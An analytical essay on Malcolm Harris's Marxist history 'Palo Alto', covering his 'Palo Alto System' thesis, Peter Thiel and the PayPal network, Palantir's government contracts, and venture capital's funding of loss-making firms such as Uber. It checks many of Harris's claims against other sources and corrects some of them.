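# Malcolm Harris on Peter Thiel and the Silicon Valley elite

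## Who is Malcolm Harris, and what does he argue about Silicon Valley?

Malcolm Harris (born 1988) is an American journalist, critic and editor. His best-known book, *Palo Alto: A History of California, Capitalism, and the World* (2023), is a Marxist history of Silicon Valley, the technology district around Stanford University, south of San Francisco. It covers the area from the railroad fortunes of the nineteenth century to the investors and founders of the twenty-first, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Harris grew up in Palo Alto and went to its public high school. According to *Palo Alto billionaire playground or Darwinian hellscape* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), students there killed themselves at four to five times the national rate during his years at the school.

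His first book, *Kids These Days* (2017), treated American millennials as "human capital", a generation trained by schooling and debt to work more for less. He published a collection of essays in 2020, and *What's Left* (2025) weighs markets, collective action and communism as answers to the climate crisis. Harris took part in Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against financial inequality. "I'm a communist," he told Olunkwa in *Malcolm Harris*, a May 2023 magazine interview, adding that he had needed to find a communist book that a commercial publisher would pay for. He told the Los Angeles Times that *Palo Alto* was not a polemic, and that he had written it as a Marxist because he thought Marxism was the best way to reach the truth of this history.

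KQED's *New Social History 'Palo Alto' Tells a Story of Laborers and Exploiters* describes the book as having five chronological parts, the last covering 2000 to 2020. Harris sold it in early 2020 as a mix of memoir and local history of about 80,000 words, but delivered a quarter of a million. The pandemic ended his plans to travel to archives, so he worked mainly from published books, along with some unpublished material such as the notebooks of Sam Darcy, a Communist Party leader on the West Coast. For the most part, he draws connections between facts gathered by other historians. Harris believes that Stanford's first president, David Starr Jordan, murdered the university's co-founder, Jane Stanford, who died of poisoning in 1905. He softened his account in proof when the historian Richard White published a more cautious investigation, but he still told the Cleveland Review of Books, "Jordan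 did it. You can't prove it," in *Palo Alto, Disinterred*.

### The Palo Alto System

The book's central idea takes its name from a way of training horses. Leland Stanford, a railroad baron and former governor of California, bred trotters, which race in harness, on a stock farm at Palo Alto. The money was in breeding, but buyers wouldn't pay for a champion's bloodline until its offspring had won races, so an owner fed animals for years before he knew what they were worth. As Harris explained to Marsh and Pareene, hosts of the podcast *The Politics of Everything*, Stanford wanted to shorten the wait.

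Stanford and his head trainer, Charles Marvin, borrowed from the German kindergarten movement and started lessons in infancy. Foals went into harness at five months, according to Harness Racing Update's *Palo Alto Stock Farm and Tattersalls Sales Arena* (2020). As yearlings they trotted short distances to build up speed, whereas other trainers had waited until a horse was grown and then worked it long and hard. Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* credits the farm with 19 consecutive world records. One colt, Arion, trotted a mile in 2 minutes 10¾ seconds at age two and sold for $125,000 before his three-year-old season. A buyer at that price is paying for promise as well as performance, which is what interests Harris. He writes of an "exclusive focus on potential and speculative value", as quoted in The New Republic's review of his book.

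Harris's account, as the Los Angeles Times retells it, also says that trainers drove the colts to the edge of collapse and that those that broke down were shot. Stanford Magazine mentions only the short distances and the records. Both versions can be true, since a sprint may lame a young animal. However, the early start and its results have support outside Harris's book, while the theme of breaking the weak depends more on his account.

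Harris then moves from the farm to the university. The Stanfords founded it in memory of their only son, who died in 1884. Jordan, who took control after Jane Stanford's death, was a eugenicist who thought people should be selectively bred to improve the human stock. He and his colleagues taught "bionomics", which studied organisms under controlled conditions, ranked them and aimed to improve them. Jordan recruited the psychologist Lewis Terman, who turned a French intelligence test into the Stanford–Binet IQ test. Terman assumed that a child's score showed what the adult could become, so it made sense to him to find gifted children early and put resources into them. He also wrote recommendation letters for the children in his study. Harris points out, in a passage The Nation quotes, that this ruined the study as science.

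Harris's third case is start-ups. When Hager asked him for a present-day example in *The Obscene Invention of California Capitalism*, he named companies that optimize "for the presentation of potential". Founders try to shorten the time between an idea and its sale, and Instagram sold for a great deal of money before it was much of a company. Harris thinks this is wasteful, because a useful business that is profitable at a modest size cannot raise money unless it promises to grow enormous.

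Harris traces venture capital practice back to the Palo Alto System, a method of training colts. He conceded to Marsh and Pareene that nobody at Stanford now knows the system in that form, though he thinks they would recognize its premises at once. The documented link runs from Stanford's university to Jordan to Terman. After Terman, there is only a resemblance between the two practices. The resemblance is real, but investors anywhere who want their money back quickly might have arrived at the same practice independently. The objection that Harris's theory explains too much starts from this possibility.

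### Forces and men

The book's refrain is "Forces, not men." The premise behind it, here called impersonal capital, is that capitalism is a system that accumulates capital through people, whatever they intend. Harris argues that if the great men of Palo Alto had never turned up, others would have done the same jobs. He does not regard people as puppets, however. In a passage that The Nation quotes, he compares them to butterflies pinned alive to a board, still wriggling. He also gives a good deal of space to organizers and radicals who resisted those forces. *The ugly side of Silicon Valley* (48 Hills, 2023) quotes a hostile New York Times review by Gary Kamiya, who called the book a work of "grand theory" that only looks like history.

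Harris considers Leland Stanford a mediocrity, which suits the premise well. Four merchants, known as the Associates, ran the railroad company, and in Harris's telling they put Stanford out front because he was the least able of them. Angry workers gathered outside his San Francisco mansion, so he moved his family to the country and in effect built a suburb. Marvin, who worked for Stanford, left a more flattering picture. He dedicated *Training the Trotting Horse* (1890) to Stanford and credited the system mainly to his "genius, thought and enterprise".

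Herbert Hoover is the central figure. He belonged to Stanford's first graduating class, in 1895, made a fortune in mines and mining finance, served as commerce secretary under two presidents and then became president. His war library at Stanford grew into the Hoover Institution, a conservative research institute that Harris says was explicitly meant to fight Marxism.

Harris also draws his account of government from Hoover. Historians use the term "associative state" for Hoover's model, in which the state brings business leaders together and helps them coordinate. Harris calls it "the ultimate cartel". Pareene asked him why these men depended on federal contracts if they hated socialism and big government. Harris sees no contradiction, because in the associative view the proper work of a government is to help the owners of industry do what they want, and a weapons contract is a good example.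 His attempt to trace the model back to the railroad Associates is weaker, because a shared word and a liking for rich partners do not show that Hoover learned the practice from them.

Harris's next figure is William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, the switch on which modern electronics depends, and campaigned for eugenics in the 1970s and 1980s. His career combined the Valley's founding technology with Jordan's old doctrine. David Packard, co-founder of the electronics firm Hewlett-Packard, matters more to the political argument. He sat on the Hoover Institution's board of overseers, rescued the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, with his own money, and served Richard Nixon as deputy secretary of defense during the Vietnam War. When Marsh remarked that Thiel, a later Hoover overseer, did not seem "a new kind of guy", Harris agreed and named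 Packard as the link between Thiel and the earlier figures.

### Was the Valley always right-wing?

Harris's continuity thesis is that the core of Silicon Valley was military and right-wing from early on, and that the familiar story of hippies inventing the personal computer and the internet is "branding". He told Marsh and Pareene that he had been ready to write a version of that story but dropped it as he read. He now says the Valley's characteristic product was the nuclear missile.

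Harris has a strong case on Silicon Valley's military ties. Silicon electronics from the area went into the Minuteman I missile, and local firms made the instruments for testing such parts. Lockheed, Fairchild Semiconductor and Hewlett-Packard all settled near the Stanford campus. In 1969 students occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory for more than a week because its staff worked on radar jamming for the bombing of Vietnam. *The Children of California Shall Be Our Children* (Beitler, 2023) recounts that the protest drove classified research off the campus. Radicals bombed computer centers at several other universities. Harris uses these attacks to separate two groups that popular history tends to merge. The New Left, the student radicals of the 1960s, saw computers as part of the war machine, while the counterculture of drugs and rock music often had no politics. The novelist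 Ken Kesey, invited to address an anti-war rally, scolded the protesters.

Harris was surprised to find how many Silicon Valley executives backed George W. Bush in the 2000 presidential election, under the slogan "B2K". Many people remember the industry of those years as liberal. Reports from the time support his account. Time's *The Republican* describes Bush's Silicon Valley campaign chief hosting 30 executives for breakfast in Palo Alto. CBS News' *How Green Is Their Valley?* lists the head of Cisco and the former head of Netscape among Bush's donors, but it also lists Netscape's co-founder Marc Andreessen and the venture capitalist John Doerr as donors to Al Gore, and Eric Schmidt, then at Novell, as a donor to both candidates.

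Sources conflict on which candidate the industry favored in 2000. *Tech Backed Kerry in 2004*, an internetnews.com report on figures from the Center for Responsive Politics, puts its contributions that year at $1.2 million for Bush and $599,000 for Gore. eWeek's *Is Bush Good for the Tech Worker?* says the industry backed Gore with both votes and money. The 1992 and 2004 elections fit the thesis poorly. In 1992 more than 150 technology leaders endorsed Bill Clinton and Gore. The Los Angeles Times' *This Time, High Tech Adores George Bush* says one of the two who announced the endorsement was the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, Packard's own company. In 2004 the industry gave $2.6 million to the Democrat John Kerry and $1.9 million to Bush.

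Harris adds that the industry's favorite part of Bush's victory was the choice of John Ashcroft as attorney general, a Christian conservative whom liberals came to regard as an enemy of privacy. In the bargain Harris describes, Ashcroft would drop the antitrust suit against Microsoft and let companies set their own terms through an "I accept" button, and the companies would sell the government data that privacy law kept it from collecting itself. This account relies on what Harris says in the podcast, and one part needs correcting. The Microsoft case ended in a 2001 settlement rather than being dropped, and The New Republic's 2026 article *How the Tech World Turned Evil* counts that outcome mostly as a defeat for the company. Some of the rest is plausible. The magazine's earlier review of *Palo Alto* recounts that within months of the September 11 attacks, the software company Oracle had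 a division selling "homeland security" products.

So the military half of the thesis is more convincing than the partisan half. Harris could reply that the associative model works under either party, and that Clinton's Democrats courted the industry as eagerly as Bush did. That is a fair answer, but it makes "right-wing" mean any government friendly to business, which explains less about Thiel's politics in particular.

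### The hippies he left out

The 2026 New Republic article tells the opposite story, in which technologists begin as "counterculture idealists" and end as monopolists. It places the decisive turn in the 2010s, when Google and Amazon stopped behaving "almost like corporate charities", as the legal scholar Tim Wu puts it. For the early years, it draws on Stewart Brand, who had traveled with Kesey's circle and published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for living outside mainstream society. In 1972 Brand reported from Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on long-haired programmers playing a computer game, and announced that computers were coming to the people. Yet the article also supports much of Harris's argument. The Pentagon's research agency funded the laboratory, and the veteran technology reporter Kara Swisher says of the founders, "I never thought they were liberal."

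*The Californian Ideology*, a 1995 essay by the English media theorists Barbrook and Cameron, offers a subtler rival account. It describes a faith that joined "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies" to the ambition of young professionals through a shared belief that information technology would set everyone free. Harris told Marsh and Pareene that the essay portrays the New Left as pro-technology, "straight up". This is unfair, because Barbrook and Cameron write that some hippies rejected scientific progress as a false god while others trusted it to bring about their ideals. Harris also complains that the essay merges the hippies with the New Left, and he is right about that.

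They also agree with Harris more than he acknowledges. They insist that the defense budget subsidized generations of computers, and they note that California's libertarian chip makers joined a state-sponsored cartel as soon as Japanese competitors threatened them, a clear example of the associative model Harris describes. But they also credit the amateurs who built the first personal computers and shared their work for free. And they argue that the ideology attracted skilled workers on short contracts because it let them feel like rebels while accepting the market.

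Harris does not answer that argument in *Palo Alto*. The Nation's reviewer approves of the book's omission of both Brand and John Perry Barlow, the Grateful Dead lyricist who campaigned for a self-governing internet. Harris confirmed to the Cleveland Review of Books that Brand is absent and that the debate over the Californian ideology is there only "by indication". He said he lacked space, and added that when he reconstructed the history, men like Brand and Kesey "weren't anywhere near what was really important".

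Harris may be right about who paid for the Valley and who profited, and the omission does little harm to that account. The Nation's reviewer defends him in the same way, arguing that Kesey's LSD parties do not explain how Microsoft and Amazon made rich people richer. But "branding" is a claim about persuasion, and to support it a historian has to show who persuaded whom. Brand and Barlow would be the first people to examine. Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* is the fullest study of Brand's circle, and according to Publishers Weekly it draws a direct line from the *Whole Earth Catalog* to the technology magazine *Wired*. If Harris rejects that connection, he would have to explain where it fails.

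Harris says a hippie who builds missiles all day should be judged by the missiles, not by his ideas about himself. By that standard, Packard's conservatism and the executives' delight at Ashcroft should matter just as little, yet Harris offers both as evidence. The hippie story also affected politics. Harris himself links it to the "Atari Democrats", the pro-market, pro-technology wing of the party that Clinton and Gore led into the White House.

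## How does he portray Peter Thiel and the PayPal network?

In *Palo Alto*, Harris presents Peter Thiel as the latest in a line of Stanford men who combined business with conservative politics. The Los Angeles Times names Herbert Hoover, William Shockley, David Packard and George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, among Thiel's predecessors. Conor (2024), a reviewer for the website Naked Capitalism, quotes Harris as caring less about these men's personal qualities than about "how capitalism has made use of them". Thiel is a good test of this approach because his biographer explains the same career through his character.

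### From the Stanford Review to PayPal

Thiel studied philosophy at Stanford in the late 1980s and stayed for law school. In 1987 he co-founded the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper. According to Moira Weigel in The New Republic (2021), the paper ran on grants from the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, which funded similar papers at Dartmouth and Cornell. It raised more money by writing to wealthy alumni about new courses on subjects such as Black hair, which it presented as scandalous. In 1995 a Bay Area think tank published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on campus multiculturalism by Thiel and David Sacks, his successor as editor. The conservative Olin Foundation gave $40,000 to publicize it.

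This history fits Harris's premise, since the role of campus provocateur already existed, with funding, before Thiel took it. It fits the idea of a Stanford tradition less well, because the same donors were funding the same role on the East Coast. Weigel thinks Stanford differed in being so close to venture capital firms. Only a golf course separated the campus from their offices on Sand Hill Road, so Thiel could take his political friends into business with him.

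Thiel worked briefly in law and finance in New York. In 1998 Max Levchin, a 23-year-old programmer, heard him lecture at Stanford on currency trading and pitched him an idea. Thiel put in $240,000, and the two founded the company that became PayPal, which let people send money to anyone with an email address. PayPal paid new users to join because the stock market was valuing internet companies by their users rather than their profits. In 2000 it merged with a rival, Elon Musk's X.com. Musk ran the merged company until senior staff threatened to quit, and the board then brought Thiel back as chief executive.

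PayPal went public in 2002, and eBay bought it soon afterwards for $1.5 billion. Thiel's stake was worth $55 million, according to a 2022 review in The New York Review of Books, and he left the day the companies announced the deal. The sale gave a group of friends money to invest at about the same time, and they already knew how each other worked. Levchin financed Yelp, which two former colleagues had started. Roelof Botha, PayPal's former finance chief, joined the venture firm Sequoia Capital and backed YouTube, which also had founders from PayPal. Thiel and others from PayPal set up their own venture firm, Founders Fund, in 2005, and it later invested in Musk's SpaceX. Success at one company helped pay for the next, and members of the group owned parts of one another's businesses. *Fortune* photographed them in 2007 dressed as gangsters and called them "the PayPal mafia".

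Thiel's best-known investment came from outside this circle. In 2004 he lent Mark Zuckerberg $500,000, Facebook's first outside money, which became a 10.2 percent stake and a board seat. David Runciman, in the London Review of Books, points out that Thiel had little faith in the company. He urged Zuckerberg to sell to Yahoo for $1 billion in 2006, sold some of his own shares soon after, and sold again when Facebook went public in 2012. By 2021, when Runciman was writing, the share price had risen tenfold. Runciman concludes that Thiel is an ordinary, nervous investor. This supports Harris's argument, because a man who misjudged his best investment and still became a billionaire looks more like a beneficiary of the system than a visionary.

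### Why Thiel and not Musk?

Honigmann (2023) observes in *The villains of Silicon Valley* that Harris puts Thiel at the center of a nexus of science fiction and well-credentialed young conservatives, while Musk is "little more than a footnote". The choice makes sense in a book about Stanford and its institutions. Thiel links the campus paper, PayPal, Facebook, the defense business and the Republican Party. Musk left a Stanford doctoral program after two days and endorsed Donald Trump only in 2024, four years after the period the book covers.

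Thiel's seat on the Hoover Institution's board, which Harris mentioned to Marsh and Pareene, is Harris's most concrete evidence that Thiel inherited a position rather than inventing one. The Hoover Institution's *Peter Thiel on "The Straussian Moment"* (2019), the page for an interview about one of Thiel's essays, introduces him only as a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, not as a board member, though it shows that he was welcome there. But a board seat reflects standing among conservatives, and people usually get one after their opinions have formed.

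### Palantir and the government

After PayPal, Thiel asked whether its software for catching fraud could catch terrorists. In 2003 he co-founded Palantir with Alex Karp, a law school classmate, and the CIA's venture fund was one of the first backers. Palantir's software joins a client's separate sets of records so analysts can search them together and look for connections, but the company does not collect data itself.

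Runciman describes how Palantir sold its software to the military. The company went to middle-ranking officers, who used the software to make charts and slides. Their superiors came to expect such presentations, and larger orders followed. In 2010 Palantir's engineers won over Michael Flynn, then a senior intelligence officer in Afghanistan, who urgently requested enough licenses for the whole force there. How well the software worked is less certain. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, Palantir let people believe that it might have helped, but *New York* magazine later found no connection.

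In 2016 Palantir sued the Army under a 1994 law that requires it to consider cheaper commercial products before paying a contractor to build new ones. A federal judge ruled in Palantir's favor shortly before that year's election. The Army then let the company compete with a prototype, and in 2019 Palantir won a contract worth as much as $800 million. Karp also renewed a $42 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The New Republic's review of *Palo Alto* puts Palantir's business with the first Trump administration at "billions of dollars". The Army and ICE contracts total at most about $840 million, so that figure would require other contracts on a similar scale.

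Palantir is a good example of Hoover's associative model. It also supports Harris's refrain of "Forces, not men", because Karp, a Democrat, and Thiel, a Trump supporter, ran the business in the same way. Karp called himself a "progressive warrior" and argued with Thiel about politics for years, but when employees objected to the ICE contract in 2018, he answered that the government, not technology companies, should decide how to use surveillance. It is hard, however, to treat Palantir's contracts as Thiel's reward for backing Trump, since the company had military customers under Barack Obama and won its decisive lawsuit while he was still president.

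### The meeting at Trump Tower

Thiel initially preferred Ted Cruz in the 2016 race. He then became a Trump delegate, spoke at the Republican convention and gave $1.25 million in the last weeks of the campaign. Runciman thinks Thiel could not lose, because the episode would fit his image as a provocateur if Trump was beaten, and he would have access that the rest of Silicon Valley lacked if Trump won.

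On December 14, 2016, five weeks after the election, Trump met the heads of the largest American technology companies at Trump Tower, in a meeting Thiel had arranged. The guests included Tim Cook of Apple, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, and the heads of Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle, Intel and IBM. Musk and Karp also attended, although Tesla was then worth barely a fifth as much as Cisco, and Karp's company, Palantir, was smaller still. Almost all the West Coast guests had supported Hillary Clinton, and Trump greeted them as "the greatest liberals in the history of the world". Jacobin's *Peter Thiel Embodies Silicon Valley's Conservative Past and Dystopian Future* describes Thiel sitting beside Trump, who grasped his hand and called him "a really special guy".

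Harris calls the meeting "a culmination of the Palo Alto System". He argues that the region by then held the densest concentration of capital in the world, and that its leaders took their place at the center of capitalism at this meeting, with the president offering to help. In his account, the system began as Leland Stanford's method for his horses and ended in a partnership with the state. This description fits the associative model better than the stock farm, since nobody at the meeting was training anything early or selling its potential.

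Harris also says the meeting changed what the companies did. In the book, he writes that they "grew willing and even eager" to deal with the government directly, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft won tens of billions of dollars in security contracts. On the podcast he went further, saying they started applying "for the first time" for prime Defense Department contracts, in which a company deals directly with the Pentagon.

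The record before 2016 contradicts the stronger version. In 2013, Amazon won a contract worth about $600 million to build a cloud computing system for the CIA. Amazon held this security contract directly, although the CIA is not part of the Defense Department. In the 1950s, IBM supplied the computers for SAGE, an Air Force system meant to detect Soviet bombers. After September 11, Oracle's Larry Ellison tried unsuccessfully to sell the government a national biometric identification system. Schmidt had chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, since early 2016, when Obama was president.

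Harris is right that the business grew. In 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud program worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But Google was not an eager contractor, since it had dropped a Pentagon contract in the meantime because its employees objected. The companies and the Pentagon were already moving toward each other before Thiel invited the companies to New York. Given his own premise, Harris should doubt that one meeting caused the change.

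Thiel had less influence inside the new administration than the seating suggested. He served on the transition team's executive committee and proposed about 150 people for senior posts. The New York Review's reviewer says a dozen got jobs, and Runciman says almost none did. *The President's Men Part I* (Ciralsky, 2017) reported that Thiel was offered the chance to head the president's Intelligence Advisory Board, which monitors the spy agencies, including some Palantir customers.

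### What Thiel says he believes

Thiel has explained his politics at length. In *The Straussian Moment*, an essay from the years after September 11, he argues that the attacks exposed a gap in modern political thought. In his account, the Enlightenment ended Europe's religious wars by treating questions about human nature and the good life as private matters, which left the West unable to understand a rich enemy who was ready to die for his faith.

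Thiel then looks for help from three thinkers. The German jurist Carl Schmitt held that politics consists in telling friends from enemies. Thiel takes this seriously but objects that the West would become like its enemy if it fought that way. The political philosopher Leo Strauss taught that even a just society may have to suspend its own rules in an emergency. Following Strauss, Thiel prefers Echelon, which he describes as the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services, to the debates of the United Nations. René Girard, who taught at Stanford, argued that people copy one another's desires, which makes them rivals and leads to violence. Thiel ends by advising a Christian statesman to side with peace in every close case.

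In *Thiel, Schmitt, and Spengler*, published in Unpopular Front, the writer John Ganz gives a darker reading. He notes that right after praising secret intelligence, Thiel quotes, in untranslated German, Oswald Spengler's prophecy that a new Caesar will replace the rule of money. Ganz takes this as Thiel's own position. But Thiel presents it as what a follower of Strauss would accept, and in the next paragraph he turns to Girard because he suspects that Strauss missed something fundamental. Thiel's praise of Echelon is easier to interpret, because he had recently co-founded a company that sold software to spy agencies and was now arguing that their work mattered more than diplomacy.

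*The Education of a Libertarian*, published by Cato Unbound in 2009, is shorter and better known. In it Thiel writes, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He blames the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, because he considers both groups hard for libertarians to win over. After an outcry, he added that he did not want to take the vote from anyone but had little hope that voting would improve things. He proposes using technology to escape politics, on the internet, in space or in floating settlements at sea. He recalls that PayPal began with the aim of creating a world currency beyond government control.

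If Thiel is Hoover's heir, Harris has to explain why Hoover wanted the state to organize business while the Thiel of 2009 wanted to get away from the state altogether. Runciman offers a possible explanation, drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a state may tax people only to protect them and their property. A libertarian who agrees with Nozick can oppose welfare and still sell security systems to the government.

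The essay, written years before the book, also takes a position opposed to "Forces, not men". Thiel writes that individual choices may still be paramount in technology, and that the fate of the world may depend on "the effort of a single person". But he rejects the idea that technology has a will of its own and will bring freedom by itself. He and Harris agree that technology does not decide the future, but they disagree about whether an individual founder can decide it.

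### Chafkin's Thiel

*The Contrarian* (2021), by the Bloomberg Businessweek reporter Max Chafkin, is the main biography of Thiel. Chafkin attributes Thiel's politics largely to his temperament, treating them as a defense against people who had rejected him. He also credits Thiel with creating the ideology that defines Silicon Valley, the pursuit of technological progress with little regard for the consequences. The New York Review's reviewer calls the explanation of Thiel's politics "cheap psychologizing" and doubts that one man could have had so much influence. Chafkin calls the replacement of Musk at PayPal "Thiel's coup", but the reviewer notes that Levchin and other senior staff planned it and asked Thiel to return. Weigel objects instead that a villain at the center of the story keeps attention on a few men as much as a hero would, and that what matters about Thiel is "whom he connects".

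Weigel portrays Thiel much as Harris does. Unlike a biography, both accounts explain why a student with Thiel's opinions found grants and a publisher waiting, and why an opponent of government could live comfortably on government contracts. But neither can explain Reid Hoffman's politics. Hoffman was at Stanford with Thiel, argued politics with him late into the night, worked at PayPal, shared in the proceeds of its sale and founded LinkedIn. He became one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. Since the two men had the same university, company and windfall behind them, something else must explain their opposite politics, and the obvious candidate is the men themselves.

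Chafkin's approach also works better on the Gawker case. Thiel secretly spent about $10 million on a lawsuit that bankrupted the news site in 2016, after years of resentment at its coverage of him. The lawsuit did little to serve the impersonal system of accumulation that Harris describes. Dispatches' *Heart of Darkness*, a mostly favorable review of *Palo Alto*, criticizes Harris's method in general as "depersonalizing". Thiel's ideas may also explain less than his temperament does. Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* finds the attempts to derive his right-wing politics from Girard unconvincing.

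### Is Thiel typical?

Harris treats Thiel as representative of the Silicon Valley elite, and others have done the same. *The Libertarian Logic of Peter Thiel*, an article in Wired, argues that he differs from his peers mainly in acting on his ideas more openly and less cautiously. A September 2024 essay in The New York Review of Books disagrees and describes Trumpism as "a minority tendency within the tech patriciate". Eight of the top twenty contributors to Joe Biden's 2024 campaign came from Silicon Valley, while the essay counts about a dozen prominent Trump supporters besides Musk. Biden also won more than 72 percent of the 2020 vote in Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, but the rich are too few among the county's voters for that result to show much about them.

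A 2017 survey by Stanford political scientists helps explain the disagreement. Technology entrepreneurs were among the most left-leaning Democrats on most questions, but they opposed government regulation, especially of their own industry. Thiel is therefore typical in wanting the government to leave his companies alone, though his views on democracy and nationalism are unusual.

Thiel did not donate to Trump's 2024 campaign, having found the first administration "crazier" and "more dangerous" than he expected. Sacks held a fundraiser that raised $12 million, and Musk spent more than $250 million on the election. Harris would predict this, since other donors took over Thiel's role. Even so, most of them came from Thiel's circle or from venture capital, his own business. Thiel had also given $15 million to the 2022 Senate campaign of J.D. Vance, who once worked at an investment firm Thiel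 co-founded and became vice president in January 2025.

The new administration gave the PayPal network many posts for its size. Sacks became White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, Thiel's former chief of staff, took over the White House science office. Ken Howery, a co-founder of both PayPal and Founders Fund, became ambassador to Denmark. For several months, Musk led a campaign to cut federal agencies. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) groups Thiel with Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen as funders of the New Right.

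Many executives outside the network also made their peace with Trump. IWMPost's *Tech Bros and Total Information Awareness* describes technology leaders at his second inauguration seated in the front row, where the president's family and former presidents usually sit. No senior figure from Microsoft came. Attendance shows a wish for good relations with the government, as the associative model predicts of business leaders under any president, but it doesn't show that they adopted his politics. By early 2026 some of the new supporters were having second thoughts, and a guest on a podcast from The Argument described "a sense of embarrassment and a sense of retreat" among them. The magazine still expects populism among right-leaning technologists to last, and treats Thiel's hostility to established institutions as sincere.

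## How does he explain the rise of investors and platform founders?

Harris argues that the world's investors hold more capital than ordinary businesses can use, and that Silicon Valley's function is to take the excess. He told Kai Wright in WNYC Studios' *Silicon Valley's History of Fumbles with Capitalism* (2023) that the region has to absorb enormous sums based on "some story about the future". In his account, founders are important because they are willing to spend this money.

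### Too much money

In Literary Hub's *Malcolm Harris on Palo Alto, the "Town That Efficiency Built"*, Harris gives the example of an investor with $100 million to place, who has no use for a bookstore because nobody can spend that much on opening one, though it may be a sound business. The investor could put the full amount into a plan to revolutionize reading for the entire world, even though that may be a terrible idea.

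The arithmetic of venture capital can make a terrible idea a reasonable bet. Most start-ups fail, so a fund depends on a few that grow fast enough to cover the rest. Investors call this pattern the "power law", according to a New Republic review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the business. Suppose a fund puts equal sums into 20 companies and expects one to succeed. That company has to return 20 times its stake for the fund to break even, so a business that doubles in value hardly helps. Harris adds that a founder only has to make the odds look like one in 15. If success still returns 20 times the stake, an investor who believes those odds expects to gain a third instead of breaking even.

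Some of the capital came from the dot-com boom, the rush into internet shares that ended in a crash in 2000 and 2001. Harris told Amy Goodman, in Democracy Now!'s *A History of California, Capitalism, and the World* (2023), that people who got rich in the boom put their money into new platforms, creating "more rich guys like themselves". Members of the PayPal network funded their friends' platforms in this way. More capital came from abroad, especially the Gulf oil states. Harris also points to a worldwide slowdown in growth, which makes high returns scarce and pushes investors toward the few places that promise them.

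Harris thinks the dot-com crash encouraged investors to take risks, because Amazon and Google survived it and came to dominate the stock market. In a passage of *Palo Alto* read aloud on The Real News Network, he writes that anyone who kept taking cues from Pets.com, which famously failed in 2000, "missed out on a lot of money".

Oracle's Larry Ellison connects this wealth to the state, since the CIA was an early customer of his. After September 11, he proposed a national identification system that would have required immigrants to hold cards. Harris told Goodman that the plan had Democratic support and came very close to succeeding, until libertarians on the right joined the left to defeat it. Harris thinks Ellison led the industry into "a new patriotic position". Even without the cards, Oracle's revenue doubled during George W. Bush's presidency, according to The New Republic's review of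 *Palo Alto*.

Harris draws "a straight line" from Ellison to Elon Musk and Google's founders. He didn't name any investments that would connect them, but Google's early funding offers some support for his general point. The company's first backers, in 1998, included Jeff Bezos of Amazon and a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, which made computers for the early internet.

### Uber's losses

Uber is an example of this process. In 2010 a group of investors put $1.6 million into what was then UberCab, a service for ordering a car by phone. In *Silicon Valley Founders Are Not the Protagonists of Reality*, a March 2022 essay in The Nation, Harris writes that to raise another round, the founder of such a company needs to have spent the previous one and to "tell a good story about where it went", even if income does not match the investment.

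Uber raised more than any private company before it, including $3.5 billion from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and chief executive, told the journalist Brad Stone that he had not wanted to raise so much so fast. He said that any money he refused would have gone to Lyft, his main American rival, which would then have grown faster and driven him out of business. Harris takes this convenient explanation at face value, but the pressure was real, because both companies were selling rides below cost and whichever ran out of cash first would lose. Business Insider's *Uber has become the symbol of everything right and wrong* put Uber's value at $60 billion while it was still private and almost nobody outside the company had seen its books.

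Uber reported operating losses of about $29 billion from 2016 to 2022. These losses hurt rivals less than Harris's account suggests. Lyft survived, and Uber, which was losing about $1 billion a year in China, sold its business there to a local competitor in 2016. Wealthy investors had backed both sides, so neither could simply outlast the other.

Uber had more success with lawmakers. In 2020 it joined other app companies in spending hundreds of millions of dollars on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as independent contractors rather than employees. It was the most expensive ballot measure in the state's history, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. The measure entitles drivers to 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only from the moment they accept a job until they finish it, which excludes the time they spend waiting for jobs.

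Harris regards this as an old practice. He told The Real News Network that the Valley was the capital of temporary labor before it was the capital of gig work, and that even earlier, pieceworkers wired computers in their unventilated kitchens. He includes stock options in this practice, although many people remember them as the way ordinary engineers got rich. He told 48 Hills that options at Hewlett-Packard were a free loan to the company, because employees in effect lent back part of their pay without interest and got nothing if the shares did badly.

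When Uber went public in 2019, the 2010 stake had multiplied nearly five thousand times, according to a September 2023 review of *Palo Alto* in The New York Review of Books. That made it worth almost $8 billion, although Uber was still losing money on its operations. This strongly supports Harris's claim that investors can get rich before a business works. He went further in 2023, telling Ben Tumin in *The Cursed Roots of Silicon Valley* that "Uber's never made any money". But Uber reported its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion, for that year, and a larger one for 2024. The people who bought shares in 2019 were therefore investing in a company that later became profitable, though its profits depend on labor costs that Proposition 22 kept down.

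Amazon had shown much earlier that investors would wait for profits, since it had no profitable year until 2003. In *The Singular Pursuit of Comrade Bezos*, a 2018 essay on Medium, Harris compared its drive for output with Soviet planning. Both Amazon and Soviet planners put volume ahead of profit, but the planners did not have to worry that customers would shop elsewhere or that shareholders would sell.

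### Where the story gets dumb

Harris writes that the process in the years after the dot-com crash "selected for and elevated certain kinds of people". His examples are Kalanick of Uber, Adam Neumann of WeWork and Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos. In the 2022 essay he says they were set apart by "an elite willingness to get in over their heads". Uber and WeWork both had more cautious co-founders, who ended up as sidekicks. Harris thinks a cautious person is of little use to an investor who needs to place a billion dollars, and he concludes that these founders were great spenders rather than great fundraisers.

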